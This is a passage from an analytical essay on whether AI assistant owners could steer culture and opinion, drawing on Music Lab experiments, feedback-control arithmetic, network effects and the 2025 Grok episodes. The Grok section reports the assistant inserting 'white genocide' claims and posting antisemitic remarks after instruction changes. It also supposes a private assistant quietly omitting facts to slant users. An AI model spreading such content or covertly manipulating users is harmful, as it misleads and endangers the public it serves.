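Some cultural patterns are also predictable from the start because many people lean the same way. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which large groups, working separately, invented names and categories for unfamiliar things and ended up with very similar systems, even though individuals differed a good deal. A planner should therefore find it easiest to move a culture towards something people already slightly favour, as listeners in every Music Lab world favoured the best songs.

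### Did the eight worlds have different tastes?

Listeners in worlds with different hits may still have had similar tastes. A reanalysis by MIT Media Lab researchers, reported by MIT News, found a measure of song quality that was consistent across all the worlds. It also found that the website's layout might explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence did.

*Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2014) uses a model of Music Lab that fits this finding. In the model, the download counts and a song's place on the page affect whether people try the song, but not whether they download it once they have heard it. The model reproduces the experiment's main conclusions, so people in the eight worlds may have liked much the same music but tried different songs. Music Lab is therefore strong evidence about what people consume but weaker evidence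 about what they want.

In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) showed some of its 12,207 participants song download counts in reverse order, so that the least popular songs looked like the biggest hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded less music overall.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. If enough people ignore the chart and pick the better option, its count rises, which gives others a reason to pick it too. But the false chart was a single intervention. An owner who kept falsifying the counts might have held the best songs down for longer, but also lost more downloads.

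### Steering without a forecast

A platform could try to control a culture without forecasting every change, by correcting deviations as they occur, as a driver does in gusty wind. Suppose the owner of the site with songs A and B wants A to get 60 per cent of the downloads, and that putting a song at the top of the page triples its weight in the formula. When A has 60 per cent, the next visitor chooses it with a probability of about 82 per cent if A is at the top and 33 per cent if B is. The owner can therefore push A's share up or down by changing which song is at the top.

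The owner can bring down A's share with fewer downloads by acting early. If A has taken 9 of the first 10 downloads, bringing its share down to 60 per cent takes roughly another 20. If the owner waits until A has 90 of the first 100, it takes roughly another 250, because A's lead is bigger.

Abeliuk and colleagues tested a more sophisticated ranking algorithm in simulations with 50 songs. It estimated each song's quality from the downloads so far and repeatedly re-ranked the list to get the most downloads from the next visitor. Ranking songs by popularity, as Music Lab did, again produced different hits in different runs. With the new algorithm, the best song got about ten times as many downloads as any other, and the results hardly differed between runs.

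The algorithm did worse when the best songs had the least appealing names, so that few people tried them. It still promoted good songs, but it couldn't reliably identify the best ones, and the results became less predictable again. Its goal was also an easy one, which was to give listeners what they liked. A planner who wanted a mediocre song to win would have to work against listeners' choices at every step.

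### When the measurements arrive late

A music site sees every download at once. Someone who wanted to move a society's values would have to rely on surveys, which take time. Suppose support for a policy is 50 per cent, an owner wants 55, and each quarter the assistant pushes support by whatever gap the latest survey shows. If each survey is one quarter out of date, support goes

$$50 \to 55 \to 60 \to 60 \to 55 \to 50 \to 50 \to 55 \to \dots$$

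and never settles. In the second quarter the owner is still looking at a survey that says 50, so the assistant pushes again although support has already reached the target.

The owner can stop these swings by correcting only half the gap each time. Support then rises to about 56 and settles near 55 within two years. But this works only if the owner knows how strong each push is. If a push has twice the expected effect, trying to correct half the gap has the same effect as correcting all of it, and support swings between 50 and 60 again. An error of that size is plausible, given how much the effect of a persuasive chatbot varies with the topic, the country and whether people have seen a warning.

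Repeated correction is therefore a good reply to the argument from unpredictability when feedback is quick and the target is something like downloads, but a weaker one when the target is attitudes or values. AI could make this kind of steering more accurate by measuring results better and more often, even without becoming more persuasive.

### Rivals and things that come in packages

Now suppose that two companies, rather than one, influence opinion. One company's assistant serves 60 per cent of a population and moves its users 10 points in favour of a policy, while a rival's serves the other 40 per cent and moves its users 10 points against. Average support rises by only 2 points, but the two groups end up 20 points further apart. Competition would stop either company from setting the average, but the resulting division might be worse than if one of them had succeeded.

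Beliefs and habits are connected, which makes it difficult to change one on its own. Jansson notes that Americans who accept that people are causing climate change also tend to favour gun regulation, although the two subjects have little to do with each other. A campaign that moved opinion on one could move the other, or fail because people associate it with their political opponents. Changes can also spread to other parts of a culture. Printing made it easier to distribute translations of the Bible, which helped set off the Reformation and changed literacy, art and the power of states.

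Schools, courts, scientific journals and equipment all keep some practices in place. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, has survived attempts to replace it with more efficient designs because people have learned to type on it. But a central authority can sometimes change a practice completely and exactly as intended, as Sweden did in 1967 when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The law required the change, and every driver wants to be on the same side as everyone else. The owner of an AI assistant has neither advantage when trying to change people's taste in music or their views on immigration.

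### AI as another kind of printing press

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that LLMs are like writing, print, markets or bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is in effect drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. Such technologies have transformed societies, sometimes in ways their rulers didn't plan. Advances in printing, for example, played an important part in the French Revolution.

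People also built institutions to limit the harm these technologies did, such as editors, peer review and libel laws for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these institutions did not appear by themselves and that they worked with varying success. If AI follows the same course, it will change culture a great deal, but its owners will have to share their influence with courts, professions and governments.

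Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI may change culture too fast for such institutions to form, and that earlier technologies still needed people to write, print and read. Farrell and colleagues deny that LLMs are agents and say that making them larger won't change this. That claim is outdated, since companies now use LLMs as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. But the comparison with print doesn't depend on it, because a chatbot's answer can still draw on other people's knowledge even if the same model can also book a flight.

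The comparison is weakest on ownership, because a few companies run the leading assistants, while a country with hundreds of printing presses has hundreds of people deciding what to print. Farrell and colleagues themselves worry about this concentration, mainly because it lets the owners keep most of the benefits.

### When everyone's friends use the same assistant

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive. Reaching so many people multiplies a small effect and can also remove the protection that friends and family provide.

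Suppose everyone in a town rates a policy at 50 on a 100-point scale, and an assistant argues for 70. Each month, a user's new view is a mixture of the assistant's position and the average view of her friends:

$$x_{\text{new}} = 0.1 \times 70 + 0.9 \times x_{\text{friends}}$$

If she is the only person in town who uses the assistant, she stays at 52 and her friends stay at 50. If everyone uses it, the town's average is also 52 after a month, but it keeps rising because her friends have moved too. It reaches 53.8 after two months and about 64 after a year, and continues towards 70. An experiment with users scattered across the country would find the 2-point effect but not this further rise.

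This leaves out anything that holds people to their original views, such as their interests, religion or upbringing. If everyone also gave a weight of 0.1 to their original view, and 0.8 to their friends' views, the town would settle at 60. In persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a conversation fades within months, which suggests that people are held to their original views in this way.

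An owner might not need to persuade everyone directly. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research in which a quarter of a group or less was enough to tip the whole group into a new norm, though researchers still dispute the threshold. The minority in such cases acts together, whereas people who have heard an argument from a chatbot may never mention it to anyone. Tipping points also make precise control difficult, because a slight difference in pressure determines whether everybody changes or nobody does.

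Concentration would also make culture more uniform, without making its hits easier to predict. In Music Lab, a song that got lucky in one world had no advantage in the other seven. If most people used the same assistant and saw the same feed, there would be only one world, and whatever got lucky there would win everywhere.

### What happened when xAI adjusted Grok

An AI assistant's owner can change its default answers for every user at once, and Elon Musk's company xAI has done so unusually openly. Its chatbot, Grok, replies to people publicly on X, so outsiders could see how its answers changed.

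In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Users noticed almost immediately. xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's instructions in future.

The next month Musk publicly complained that Grok was repeating the traditional media's account of political violence, and said he was working on it. In early July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted the posts and apologised. It blamed an update, live for about 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

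Musk could still get a specific answer changed. That July, according to the New York Times, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a subject Musk often raises. But when the newspaper put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok, it found that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half and to the left on about a third, most of them about social issues.

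So an owner can rewrite one answer overnight but has much less control over what happens to the others. The test also measured only Grok's answers, not whether they changed readers' minds, which would be even further from the owner's control.

These episodes may make owners look clumsier than they are, because people hear only about attempts somebody notices. Grok's changes were crude and its replies were public. A private assistant that left certain facts out of its summaries would be much harder to catch, and publishing its instructions wouldn't reveal a slant that came from its training.
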